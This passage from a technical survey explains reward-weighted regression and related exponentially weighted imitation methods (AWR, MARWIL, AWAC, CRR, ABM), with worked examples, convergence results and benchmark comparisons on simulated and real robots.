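Operational-space control specifies a movement in the coordinates of the task, such as the path of a robot's hand, and computes the joint motor commands to produce it. An arm with more joints than the task requires can produce the same hand acceleration with infinitely many commands. Formulas exist for the best one, but they rely on an accurate model of the arm, and small errors in the model can make the system unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the commands without such a model.

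Plain regression fails here because the average of two valid commands may not be valid. Peters and Schaal divided the arm's positions and velocities into small regions, within which averaging is safe, and fitted a separate linear controller in each. Controllers in neighbouring regions could still use the spare joints in different ways. To prevent this, the cost function penalised the squared difference between the command and a default command that pulls the arm towards a rest posture. Each region had its own τ.

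Peters and Schaal recorded the acceleration that the hand actually achieved and treated it as the requested acceleration, so every training example was a correct answer to some request. The weights were needed only for choosing among correct answers, which is much easier than discovering one.

The problem is also limited to immediate rewards, with each example consisting of one state, one action and one score. The distribution of states is fixed and actions do not affect what happens later, so the method does not have to determine which earlier actions led to a result. Training a language model on single responses to prompts has the same structure. Peters and Schaal expected the approach to extend to delayed rewards but did not test this in 2007.

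Peters and Schaal tested reward-weighted regression on two simulated arms. Each arm first made random movements to collect initial data, then practised with its own controller plus some random noise. The three-joint arm needed about two hours of real-time training. It traced a figure of eight accurately, with motor commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones. The seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed the path almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal thought it probably needed more training and more careful tuning of the regions. In the journal version, an hour was enough for the seven-joint arm, in a setup optimised for it.

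The journal version also includes a physical robot, a Mitsubishi PA-10 arm, which learned joint velocities instead of motor torques. It learned its controller while already tracing the figure of eight, and its path came close to that of the standard analytical controller. Neither paper reports training the arms with a competing learning algorithm. The experiments therefore show that reward-weighted regression can solve this kind of problem, but give little evidence on whether it does so better than the alternatives.

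### Adding a constant to every reward

Many tasks have rewards that can be negative, and weights can't be. One remedy is to add a constant to every reward and use the result directly as a linear weight. Another is to take an exponential. The two behave very differently, as the cup example shows when every motion earns 100 extra points:

| Weight | Handle | Rim | Push | Average reward, without the extra points |
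|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the operator) | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 5.00 |
| r | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 7.60 |
| r + 100 | 0.210 | 0.505 | 0.286 | 5.12 |
| exp(r/5) | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.087 | 7.20 |
| exp((r + 100)/5) | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.087 | 7.20 |

With linear weights, the extra 100 points give rewards of 110 and 100 nearly equal weight, so one round of training has almost no effect. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, point out this slowdown and note that Dayan and Hinton had also observed it. With exponential weights, the constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(100/5), which cancels. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the same invariance, measuring errors in a fitted reward only up to an added constant.

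The adaptive rule for τ loses some of this advantage. Since β is the weighted average cost, adding 1 to each of the three costs above would lower the new τ from 4.4 to 0.8 and flatten the weights. Multiplying all costs by ten does not change the weights, because β also grows tenfold.

A constant that differs between states doesn't cancel, even at a fixed temperature. If every action in one state earns 10 points more than in another, that state's records weigh exp(10/β) times as much, and a network with limited capacity will fit them at the expense of the rest. Peng and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting V(s) from the return, which brought a large improvement with deep networks.

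### When the exponential changes the best action

Exponential weights can change which action is optimal. Štrupl and colleagues show this with a two-action example, which disproves Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward leaves the optimal solution unchanged. The first action always earns 1 point. The second earns 2 points a third of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2/3, so the first is better. If each outcome is weighted by 3^r, which is exp(r/β) with β ≈ 0.91, the first action has a weight of 3 and the second averages (9 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.67. Training on these weights favours the worse action because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to high rewards.

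Here the reversal happens at any β below about 1.44. It requires randomness in the rewards, which the arm problem lacks because its cost depends only on the state and the command. Weighting by the exponential of Q(s,a), the average over outcomes, also avoids the reversal, but requires an estimate of Q.

### Convergence to the best policy

For this reason Štrupl and colleagues used linear weights in their proof that reward-weighted regression finds the best possible policy. The proof covers problems with many steps, where the weight on an action is the return that followed it. Each round collects new data with the current policy πₙ and then solves the weighted likelihood exactly, which gives

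πₙ₊₁(a|s) = πₙ(a|s) Qₙ(s,a) / Vₙ(s)

If only the first action changes and later actions follow the old policy, the expected return rises by the variance of Qₙ(s,a) under πₙ, divided by Vₙ(s). For the cup, the same calculation gives 13/5 = 2.6 points. The policy therefore improves in every state where its actions differ in value.

The values converge because they keep rising but can't exceed a maximum. Each round multiplies the ratio between two actions' probabilities by the ratio of their Q values. If one action's value stays 10% below another's, its relative probability falls by a tenth every round and approaches zero. Only actions with the highest value remain, and a policy that always takes the highest-valued action under its own value function is optimal, so the values converge to the optimum.

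The result holds for continuous as well as discrete actions, but the assumptions are strict:

- all rewards are positive;
- the initial policy gives every action some probability;
- rewards and transitions vary continuously over a bounded range of states and actions;
- the algorithm knows Q and V exactly;
- the policy can take any form in each state, independently of the others.

With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimal value eventually shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the ratio of each round's gap to the previous one approaches one half. Convergence can be much slower with continuous actions. If actions range from 0 to 1 and action a is worth 1 + a, the gap after n rounds shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, because there are always actions almost as good as the best.

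Štrupl and colleagues don't say how many rounds pass before the geometric rate sets in. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives explicit bounds on the number of rounds the same update needs to come within ε of the optimum. For a single decision, the bound grows only with log(1/ε). It guarantees that the cup policy is within 0.1 points of the maximum after 12 rounds, and by direct calculation it takes 9. For discounted problems with many steps, the bound is proportional to 1/ε^p, where p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Typical problems may take fewer rounds, but standard planning algorithms have a guarantee of log(1/ε) in the same setting. Brun and Sun see some merit in the slowness, because the policy never changes abruptly. They also cover initial policies that leave some actions untried, and show that the method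 then converges to the best policy that uses only the actions it started with.

Convergence is simpler when the weights are exponential and each action has a fixed reward. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) states that, under ideal conditions, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). A hundred rounds at temperature β are then equivalent to one round at β/100, and with more rounds the probability concentrates on the actions with the highest reward.

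Neural networks violate the last assumption in the list. A network shares its parameters across states, so it usually can't match the target in all of them. Štrupl and colleagues show that the fit gives more weight to errors in states that the policy visits often and that have high values. The policy may get worse in a low-value state so that it can improve in another, and the argument about probability ratios no longer applies. The EM bound still holds for a limited policy in the one-decision problem, so the objective doesn't fall, but it can stop rising too early. For example, a narrow bell curve initially centered on the worse of two handles produces almost no records of the better one, so its weighted average stays where it is. According to Štrupl and colleagues, one can expect at most convergence to a local optimum with function approximation.

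The proof also depends on collecting new data from the current policy, πₙ, in every round. If the data comes from older policies, its action frequencies no longer match πₙ, and the update needs a correction. Štrupl and colleagues left that case to future work.

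## Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) extends reward-weighted regression to neural networks and to tasks whose rewards arrive long after the actions that produced them. Peng, Kumar, Zhang and Levine published it in 2019, after other researchers had arrived at nearly the same update twice, once while estimating values for continuous control and once while imitating recorded game play.

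### One round of training

AWR repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts for a while, and its states, actions and rewards go into a buffer that also holds data from earlier rounds.
2. A value network V learns to predict returns by minimising Σᵢ (Rᵢ − V(sᵢ))² over the buffer, where Rᵢ is the return that followed action aᵢ.
3. The policy network learns from the same records by maximising Σᵢ exp((Rᵢ − V(sᵢ))/β) log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ).

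Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary supervised learning on recorded data.

The difference Rᵢ − V(sᵢ) estimates the advantage from a single outcome. In the cup example, with V = 5 and β = 5, any grip that gets the cup to the shelf has a return of 10 and a weight of about 2.72. A lucky grip on the rim counts as much as a successful grip on the handle, although the rim grip's true advantage of 1 would give it a weight of only 1.22. Peng and colleagues used TD(λ), which blends the observed rewards with the value network's predictions of later ones, to reduce the noise that builds up over long episodes, but noisy returns can still distort the weights.

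### Improvement over a mixture of old policies

Where reward-weighted regression maximises the expected return, AWR maximises the improvement over the data policy, which is the expected return of π minus that of μ. The expected return of μ is constant with respect to π, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. But it turns the return in the exponent into an advantage, which removes reward-weighted regression's bias towards states with high returns.

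The second change is the buffer, which mixes records from many policies, whereas Peters and Schaal assume that the records come from the current policy. Štrupl and colleagues note that Hachiya, Peters and Sugiyama had earlier found a way to reuse old samples in reward-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues treat the buffer as coming from a single data policy μ, a mixture that weights each old policy in proportion to how often it visited the state. Fitting V to the buffer averages the old policies' values with the same weights, so there is no need to label each record with the policy that produced it.

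Suppose an old policy visited a state three times with an average return of 2, and the latest policy visited it once with a return of 6. The value network learns the average of all four returns, which is 3. The latest policy's action has an estimated advantage of 3, even if 6 is an ordinary return for that policy. AWR's target improves on the mixture of the two policies, but not necessarily on the latest policy.

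This also explains why a large buffer slows learning. Peng and colleagues added about 2,000 steps per round to a buffer of 50,000, so the latest policy supplied about 4% of the data. Imagine that the latest policy has discovered an action that no earlier policy took, that it now always takes this action, and that the action's return exceeds the alternatives by 2β. Its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times theirs. If every policy visited the state equally often, the next policy's probability of taking the new action depends on the buffer size:

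| Buffer size | Latest policy's share of the data | Probability of the new action after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40% | 83% |
| 50,000 | 4% | 24% |
| 500,000 | 0.4% | 3% |

The target is a reweighted copy of μ, and μ changes slowly when old records stay in the buffer for many rounds. Peng and colleagues found that small buffers made training unstable, possibly because the networks overfitted, while large buffers made it steadier but slower.

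Third, AWR keeps β fixed instead of adapting it to the data. It also caps each weight at 20, which prevents a few records from dominating the update. As a result, all actions with advantages above about 3β get the same weight.

Peng and colleagues left open whether repeated rounds converge. The proofs by Štrupl and colleagues and by Brun and Sun don't answer this question, because they cover only linear weights and fresh data from the current policy.

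### Scores on simulated robots

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task. On Ant, where a four-legged robot must run forward, AWR scored 5067 and reward-weighted regression only 181. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading algorithm that trains its policy to favor actions the critic scores highly while keeping its choices somewhat random, reached 5909. SAC's lead over AWR was larger on Humanoid, where SAC scored 8048 and AWR 4996.

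The poor result for reward-weighted regression agrees with earlier evidence. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) trained neural-network policies with it, using linear weights based on how far each return exceeded the worst one in the round. The scores below are averages over all of training, so they are not comparable with those of Peng and colleagues. TRPO is a policy-gradient method that limits the KL divergence of each update.

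| Task | Random actions | Reward-weighted regression | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 77 | 4862 | 4870 |
| Swimmer | −2 | 61 | 96 |
| Hopper | 8 | 553 | 1183 |
| Two-legged walker | −2 | 136 | 1194 |

Reward-weighted regression was the only gradient-based method in the comparison that needed no tuning, and it nearly matched TRPO at balancing the pole. On harder tasks it improved quickly at first and then much more slowly. The linear weights may be partly responsible, since they give slightly better trajectories almost the same weight as good ones. When the pole-balancing policy received only limited sensor readings, reward-weighted regression scored 69, slightly below random actions, while TRPO scored 960.

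Peng and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. Performance dropped noticeably without the baseline V(s), and training became unstable when each round used only the latest policy's data. Replacing TD(λ) with plain returns did less harm, and the method stayed competitive on most tasks.

AWR also matched or beat PPO at training a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog to imitate reference motions. Reward-weighted regression did poorly on the humanoid's acrobatics, such as a cartwheel and a spinning kick, but much better on the dog's gaits.

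Part of the gap to SAC comes from implementation details rather than the weighted likelihood. Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived AWR, MPO and SAC from one objective and then exchanged their implementation details. Much of SAC's performance came from training two critics and using the lower estimate, and from squashing actions smoothly into the permitted range. Benchmark scores therefore reflect these details as well as the underlying algorithms. Neither detail transferred well to AWR or MPO, so adding SAC's components to AWR is not a simple way to close the gap.

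### Why AWR needs so much data

AWR learns slowly. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, ran it again with much smaller budgets:

| Task | AWR, 100,000 steps | SAC, 100,000 steps | AWR, 1 million steps | SAC, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −0.4 | 5492 | 2506 | 10433 |
| Walker | 67 | 493 | 1668 | 4146 |
| Hopper | 110 | 1197 | 1533 | 3167 |
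| Humanoid | 500 | 645 | 639 | 5376 |

Kozakowski and colleagues trace the problem to states that occur only once in the buffer, where there is no other action to compare even a bad one with. They prove that if every state in the buffer has only one action, AWR's update converges to a policy that clones the buffer's actions, and the rewards have no effect. This condition almost always holds in continuous control.

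A small game called BitFlip demonstrates the failure. The state is a row of N bits plus a step counter, and each of the five moves flips one bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 earns a point, and the reverse loses one. The best strategy is trivial and earns 5 points, but when N is large, there are so many starting positions that states rarely repeat. After ten rounds of 1,000 steps, AWR's results were already getting worse at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even a single 0.

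The theorem applies to a network that fits every record perfectly. AWR scored 5067 on Ant, a task where states almost never repeat, so with enough data the network must be generalising between similar states well enough for the weights to matter. The theorem is therefore a better guide to AWR's early training than to its eventual performance.

Kozakowski and colleagues' remedy, Q-value weighted regression (QWR), stores the policy that produced each record. For each state, it samples several new actions from that policy, so that there are actions to compare, and weights them with a learned estimate of Q. QWR still did well on BitFlip at N = 30 and scored 5675 on Humanoid after a million steps. Its critic also uses a version of Q-learning, which could account for some of the gain. However, a variant whose critic only estimated the old policy's returns still scored 1691 on Half-Cheetah and 1052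 on Walker after 100,000 steps, far above AWR.

### Fixed datasets

AWR needs no modification to work offline, because a fixed dataset can take the place of the buffer. Peng and colleagues tested this with a million steps per task from an SAC-trained policy. AWR generally matched or outperformed that policy and was competitive with algorithms designed for offline learning. Kozakowski and colleagues describe AWR as much more robust than PPO or SAC in this setting.

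Each of these datasets came from a single competent policy, so even unweighted behaviour cloning should get close to that policy's score. Weighting can help more when the data mixes good and bad behaviour. Wang, Xiong and colleagues had tested that case in 2018 with a method very similar to AWR, in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*.

### MARWIL: the same weights from imitation learning

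Wang and colleagues wanted to train a game-playing agent on human replays without a simulator or the players' action probabilities. Their method, monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning (MARWIL), is behaviour cloning with each action weighted by exp(A/β). (Their β is the inverse of the temperature used here.) Like AWR, MARWIL estimates the advantage as the observed return minus a learned V(s). It then divides this estimate by a running average of the size of the advantages, so that β has a similar effect in every game. The paper applies MARWIL to a fixed batch of data and leaves repeated rounds of self-generated data to future work.

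The derivation runs in the opposite direction from that of Peng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues begin with the weighted loss, ask which policy it imitates, and show that this policy is the exponentiated target. They then prove that the target is at least as good as μ in every state. In fact, they prove this for any policy π̃ that satisfies

g(π̃(a|s)) = g(μ(a|s)) + h(s, A(s,a))

where g is increasing and h increases with the advantage. Choosing g = log and h = A/β − log Z(s) gives the exponential weights.

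A short argument shows why the result holds. Probabilities add up to one, so if some actions gain probability, others lose it. Since h increases with the advantage, there is a threshold t such that actions with advantages above t gain and those below t lose. The change in expected advantage is

Σ (π̃(a|s) − μ(a|s)) (A(s,a) − t)

and no term in this sum is negative. The expected advantage under μ is zero, so under π̃ it is at least zero. If that holds in every state, π̃ is at least as good as μ everywhere.

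The exponential is therefore one choice among many. Wang and colleagues also suggest the weight max(A/β, 0) + ε, with a small positive ε. In the earlier three-action example with β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives probabilities of about (0.01, 0.07, 0.92) and raises the expected Q from 1.9 to 3.82, compared with 3.41 for the exponential. AWR's capped weights also never decrease as the advantage grows, so the same argument applies to them if the advantages are exact and the network matches the target.

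A second result covers networks that fit the target imperfectly. It bounds the improvement of the trained policy π_θ over μ from below by three terms. With a temperature β, they are:

- a gain of β D_KL(π̃ ‖ μ)/(1 − γ);
- a loss proportional to the square root of the divergence between π_θ and π̃;
- a loss that grows with √D_KL(π̃ ‖ μ)/(1 − γ)², because the new policy visits different states.

The factor (1 − γ)² makes this guarantee very weak. Even with a perfect fit and a typical discount of γ = 0.99, the bound can be positive only if D_KL(π̃ ‖ μ) is below about 0.00005. Useful updates have a far larger divergence. In the three-action example, it was already 0.03 at the mild temperature of β = 5. So the evidence that MARWIL works with neural networks is almost entirely experimental.

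A peer reviewer of *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (2018) raised a related problem. Training measures the fit on states that μ visited, and a good fit there guarantees nothing about other states the new policy may reach. Another reviewer replied that the choice of states doesn't change the best policy within each state. That is correct if the network can match the target everywhere and the data covers every state, but neither condition holds in large games.

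### Experiments with noisy data

The most controlled test of MARWIL used a simplified football game in which one player tries to score with no goalkeeper. The player chooses to dash, turn or kick, picks a direction, and sets the force of a dash or kick. Wang and colleagues mixed actions from a perfect policy with random ones, so that good actions made up between 10% and 50% of the data, and added noise. In every setting, MARWIL had the highest average winning rate of the learning methods over three runs. Even plain cloning could beat the policy that generated the data, partly because the learned policies acted with less noise.

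An experiment in a driving simulator used data from ten races driven by a good rule and ten driven at random. It compared MARWIL with a policy gradient that weighted each action by 1 + A/β. This weight is the linear approximation to exp(A/β), so the two methods nearly agree at high temperatures, but it turns negative for actions with an advantage below −β. Cloning scored 2710. At β = 4 the policy gradient scored 6396 and MARWIL 5583, while at β = 1 MARWIL scored 9492 and the policy gradient 7152. Both methods' scores were still rising as β fell to 1, the lowest temperature tested, so the experiment doesn't show at what point sharper weights would start to lower the score.

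Wang and colleagues trained an agent on millions of human replays of King of Glory, a mobile battle game. They report that the agent reached the level of an experienced player in one-on-one matches, but the test was proprietary and the paper gives no scores.

Wang and colleagues cite REPS and MPO as related work, but not reward-weighted regression. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) later grouped MARWIL and AWR with AWAC and critic-regularized regression because most of these methods use a similar exponentially weighted imitation update. AWAC and critic-regularized regression take their weights from a learned Q-function.

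### Fitted Q-iteration by advantage-weighted regression

The name "advantage-weighted regression" is about a decade older than AWR. Neumann and Peters used it in *Fitted Q-iteration by Advantage Weighted Regression* for a method that applies the weights first to the value function and then to the policy.

Their starting point was fitted Q-iteration, an offline form of Q-learning. With continuous actions, finding the maximum in the Q-learning target requires an expensive search at every recorded step. Neumann and Peters replaced the maximum with the value of a policy that merely favours better actions. To estimate it, they minimised

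Σᵢ wᵢ (Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) − V(sᵢ))²

where wᵢ is the exponential of the advantage divided by a temperature. The best V for a single state is the weighted average of its Q values. In the three-action example this is 3.41 at β = 1, between the plain average of 1.9 and the maximum of 4. The method evaluates Q only at recorded actions, so it needs no search.

Neumann and Peters standardised the advantages in each state by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the standardised advantages have the same normal distribution in every state, the normalising constant is also the same in every state and cancels. Their formula for the policy omits the factor μ, but they also left out the correction for how often each action appears in the data. Leaving out this correction in effect restores μ and produces the exponentiated target. Once the values had converged, they fitted the policy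 as in reward-weighted regression, with the advantage in place of the reward.

They compared the method with a version of fitted Q-iteration that used regression trees and searched for the best action. The two performed similarly at swinging up a pendulum. On a two-link pendulum, the tree-based method learned faster, but the weighted method ended with better policies. The difference was clearest in pushing a mass through a three-dimensional maze, where the tree-based policy applied almost random forces in two of the three directions, while the weighted method produced smooth, purposeful movements.

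The weighted method was also about 9 to 22 times as fast, taking 46 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours on the pendulum. But it estimated values by averaging over nearby states, using a similarity measure that the user had to choose by hand. Neumann and Peters expected this approach to work poorly when states have many dimensions.

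## Weights from a learned critic: AWAC and critic-regularized regression

AWR and MARWIL estimate an action's advantage from the return that followed it. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Ziyu Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a gambling machine with two arms to show how this can go wrong. Arm one pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 0.5, while arm two always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of arm one.

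The data then fall into three equal parts: losing pulls of arm one, winning pulls of arm one, and pulls of arm two. A winning pull has a weight of exp(1/β), which is larger than arm two's exp(0.9/β) at every temperature β. The wins on arm one therefore outweigh all the pulls of arm two, even before the losing pulls add their small weights, so a policy trained on these weights always prefers arm one. Arm one's share is lowest at β ≈ 0.46, where it is still 58%, and lowering β to 0.05 raises it to 88%.

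We now replace each return with the action value Q, which is 0.5 for arm one and 0.9 for arm two. Arm one has twice as many records, so arm two gets more total weight when exp(0.4/β) is greater than 2, that is, when β is below about 0.58.

| Weight | Arm one | Arm two | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% | 0.63 |
| exp(return/β), β = 0.2 | 62% | 38% | 0.65 |
| exp(Q/β), β = 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 0.81 |

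This is the same effect as in the two-action example of Štrupl and colleagues. Subtracting V from the return doesn't remove the effect, because V cancels within a state.

### A bootstrapped critic and a weighted actor

Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC; Nair et al., 2020) and critic-regularized regression (CRR; Wang et al., 2020) compute their weights from a learned Q. Both repeat two updates on batches of recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.

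The critic update moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γ E[Q̄(s′,a′)]

where Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the critic and the average E runs over actions a′ drawn from the current policy π. This is called bootstrapping, because the target contains one of the critic's own estimates. Q-learning would take the maximum over a′ instead of the average.

The actor update trains the policy with AWR's weighted likelihood, but the advantage in the weight exp(A/β) is now Q(s,a) minus an estimate of V(s), obtained by evaluating Q at actions from π. AWR's advantage measures how good an action was when the data policy μ made all the later choices, while the critic estimates how good it would be if the current policy π made them. On a fixed dataset, AWR therefore makes a single improvement over μ. AWAC and CRR can make several, because a better policy changes the weights by raising Q for actions that lead to states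 where it does well.

However, the critic's target now depends on Q at actions that may not be in the data, so errors like the overrated flick of the cup can return. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) asked why weights from an unreliable Q should work better than maximising it, and why the policy can't simply maximise Q if it is reliable.

Part of the answer is that weighting mostly requires Q to rank recorded actions, which it was trained on directly, while maximising Q searches all possible actions and tends to find the ones with the largest errors. A policy trained only on recorded actions also tends to propose similar actions for the critic's target, which limits the error there. Wang and colleagues analyse problems with finitely many states and actions, assuming an exact Q for the recorded data. They prove that CRR then never chooses an action missing from the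 data and that no round makes the policy worse, but these guarantees do not extend to neural networks.

The experimental evidence comes from a comparison with D4PG, an algorithm that trains its policy to output actions the critic scores highly. CRR and D4PG used the same type of critic, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. When trained only on recorded data to make a simulated humanoid run, D4PG scored 1 and CRR with exponential weights scored 586. D4PG used smaller networks than CRR, but only because it did worse with CRR's larger ones.

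### The advantage-weighted behaviour model

The method most similar to CRR is the advantage-weighted behaviour model (ABM), which Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020) developed in *Keep Doing What Worked* for robot data that mix several tasks. Several of these researchers also worked on CRR. If a robot has practised both lifting and stacking blocks, many of its recorded actions are useless or harmful for the task at hand, so keeping a new policy close to all of them limits how much it can improve.

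ABM therefore trains two policies. The first, called the prior, imitates only the recorded actions that pass a test. To test an action, ABM adds the rewards over the next few recorded steps to the estimated value of the state where those steps end. The action passes if this sum is at least V(s), the value under the current policy of the state where the action was taken. Early in training, the policy is poor and most actions pass. As the policy improves, V(s) rises and fewer actions pass, until only those from the best stretches of the data remain.

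The second policy then maximises Q while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the prior. One version does this with MPO's update, which draws new actions from the prior and weights them by exp(Q/β).

Siegel and colleagues tested ABM on a real Sawyer robot arm with seven block tasks, the hardest of which was to stack one block on another and let go. The original training run needed over 200 hours to learn that task. Using about two weeks of logged data, ABM relearned all seven tasks in less than 12 hours, without collecting any new data for training. In simulation, it also learned to bring a block to the corner or the centre of the workspace, although the robot had never practised either task. It was enough to compute new rewards for the old recordings. (Those rewards came from formulas, but a model of human judgements could also supply them.)

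The prior still has the bandit's problem, because its test uses observed returns. Wins on arm one pass the test, as does every pull of arm two, so the prior makes the two arms equally likely. The second policy may correct this, depending on how far it can move from the prior. If the test uses Q instead of observed returns, arm one always fails and the policy always pulls arm two.

CRR makes this change and also drops the second policy, so the policy trained by weighted imitation is the final one. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of observed returns by putting five steps of recorded rewards back into CRR's advantage estimate, and performance fell.

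### CRR's filters and exponential weights

The simplest CRR weight is a binary filter, which is 1 if a recorded action's estimated advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. The alternative is the exponential weight exp(A/β), clipped at 20 as in AWR. Wang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, after finding on a few tasks that values from 0.1 to 3 made little difference. The clipping may be one reason, since at β = 0.1 every action with an advantage above 0.3 gets the maximum weight of 20.

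CRR estimates the advantage by comparing the recorded action with m = 4 actions a₁, …, a₄ drawn from the current policy. There are two versions:

A_mean(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (1/m) Σⱼ Q(s,aⱼ)

A_max(s,a) = Q(s,a) − maxⱼ Q(s,aⱼ)

With only four draws, A_mean can be too high by chance and let a poor action through the filter. A_max is pessimistic by design, because the recorded action has to beat the best of the four.

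The earlier state has μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (1, 2, 4). If the policy starts equal to μ and the average is exact, the threshold is V = 1.9. The filter removes the worst action and keeps the others in proportion, giving probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 and an expected Q of 2.8. In the next round the threshold is 2.8, so only the best action passes. The filter therefore puts all the probability on the best action after two rounds, without a temperature. Exponential weights at β = 1 give the best action a probability of 75% in every round, because V cancels within a state and neither μ nor Q changes in this example.

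The max version is much stricter. In the first round, a record of the best action passes only if none of the four draws is that action, which happens 41% of the time. A record of the middle action passes only if all four draws are the worst action, which happens 6% of the time. About a tenth of all records pass, and four fifths of those are of the best action.

The choice between mean and max matters for the filter, because the subtracted number determines which records it keeps. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the choice could matter, since both options subtract a number that depends only on the state. This is nearly right for exponential weights, where the subtraction only changes how much each state counts.

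CRR can also use the critic at run time, by drawing several actions from the trained policy and picking one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). This applies the exponential weighting a second time, to π instead of μ. If the policy already matches its target and there are many draws, the resulting distribution is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(2Q(s,a)/β), which is the same as halving β. In the three-action state, that would raise the expected Q from 3.41 to 3.93.

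The gains in practice were often smaller. On a humanoid running down a corridor, for example, the exponential version's score rose from 902 to 918. Wang and colleagues found that this step helped mainly when the policy was weak and rarely did harm, so they recommend it when the extra computation is available.

### Where each weight wins

The main tests used RL Unplugged, a collection of recordings that includes agents' early failures as well as their later successes. The table shows a selection of the results:

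| Task | Cloning | D4PG | CRR, exponential | CRR, binary mean | CRR, binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 855 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Two-legged walker | 417 | 939 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
| Cheetah run | 407 | 308 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Inserting a ball | 385 | 154 | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Humanoid run | 382 | 1 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid in a corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
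| Rodent timing task | 325 | 16 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

Wang and colleagues explain the differences by how much data each weight discards. A simple task needs few examples, so copying only the best actions works better than the exponential, which gives mediocre ones too much weight. A humanoid needs far more examples because it has many joints to coordinate. On the humanoid run, the binary filter kept only 10–12% of the recorded actions with the mean and 2–5% with the max. Scores fell as more data was discarded, from 586 for the exponential, which discards nothing, to 412 for the mean filter and 226 for the max filter. The max filter did worse than plain cloning, which scored 382.

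This explanation fits the humanoid tasks well, but difficulty alone doesn't determine which weight is best. Inserting a ball is also hard, and the rodent task requires memory, yet the binary filter had the highest score on both. ABM, which also filters, scored only 302 on the humanoid run. Siegel and colleagues had tried exponential weights in ABM and found no significant difference, but they didn't test on a humanoid.

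Wang and colleagues also found that the filter accepted a larger share of recorded actions as the policy's score rose. It should accept a smaller share, because fewer recorded actions should beat a better policy. They suspect that a better policy raises the critic's targets, which also raises Q for poor recorded actions, until some of them look better than what the policy would do and CRR starts to copy them. The max version partly compensates by using a higher threshold.

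The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods would perform in use. For each training run, Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 50,000 updates, ran every saved version in the simulator for 300 episodes and reported the best result. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose a policy this way, and a method whose performance peaks and then declines would do worse than its reported score.

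### AWAC: recorded data first, then practice

Nair and colleagues wanted a policy that learns from recorded data and then keeps improving through practice. They first tried existing methods on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories:

- SAC gained little from having the recordings in its buffer. When its policy started as a clone of the data, performance dropped at the beginning of practice.
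- BEAR, the offline algorithm introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, started well but then improved very slowly. It relies on the kind of learned model of μ that fits poorly once practice begins.
- AWR improved steadily, but it was about ten times slower than the methods that bootstrap a critic.

AWAC combines a bootstrapped critic with AWR's weighted likelihood, and uses the same critic and policy updates in offline training and online fine-tuning. Its buffer initially contains only the offline data. Once fine-tuning begins, the policy's own trajectories join the buffer, and μ becomes a mixture of the behaviour in the offline data and the policy's recent behaviour. The policy can then move further from the offline data while staying close to the buffer, and AWAC doesn't need a model of μ that must be refitted as the buffer changes.

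The hardest simulated tests used a five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door by its latch, or pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The reward indicated only whether the task was complete, so a policy that never succeeded by chance had nothing to learn from. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a policy trained on them by behavior cloning.

| Task | Success of a clone of the data | Success of AWAC after practice | Practice steps |
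|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the pen | 76% | 98% | 800,000 |
| Opening the door | 0% | 95% | 800,000 |
| Carrying the ball | 1% | 54% | 4 million |

AWAC mastered the pen task after 120,000 steps, or 20 minutes of movement. At that rate, the 4 million steps with the ball correspond to about 11 hours, after which the policy still failed almost half the time. These runs leave out Z(s) because estimating it lowered the success rates. Most of the other methods made no real progress on the door or the ball in the time allowed. Nair and colleagues' own version of ABM, which took its advantages from Q, made some progress. Its main remaining difference from AWAC was the separately trained prior, so the result supports their view that modelling the data hinders improvement once practice begins.

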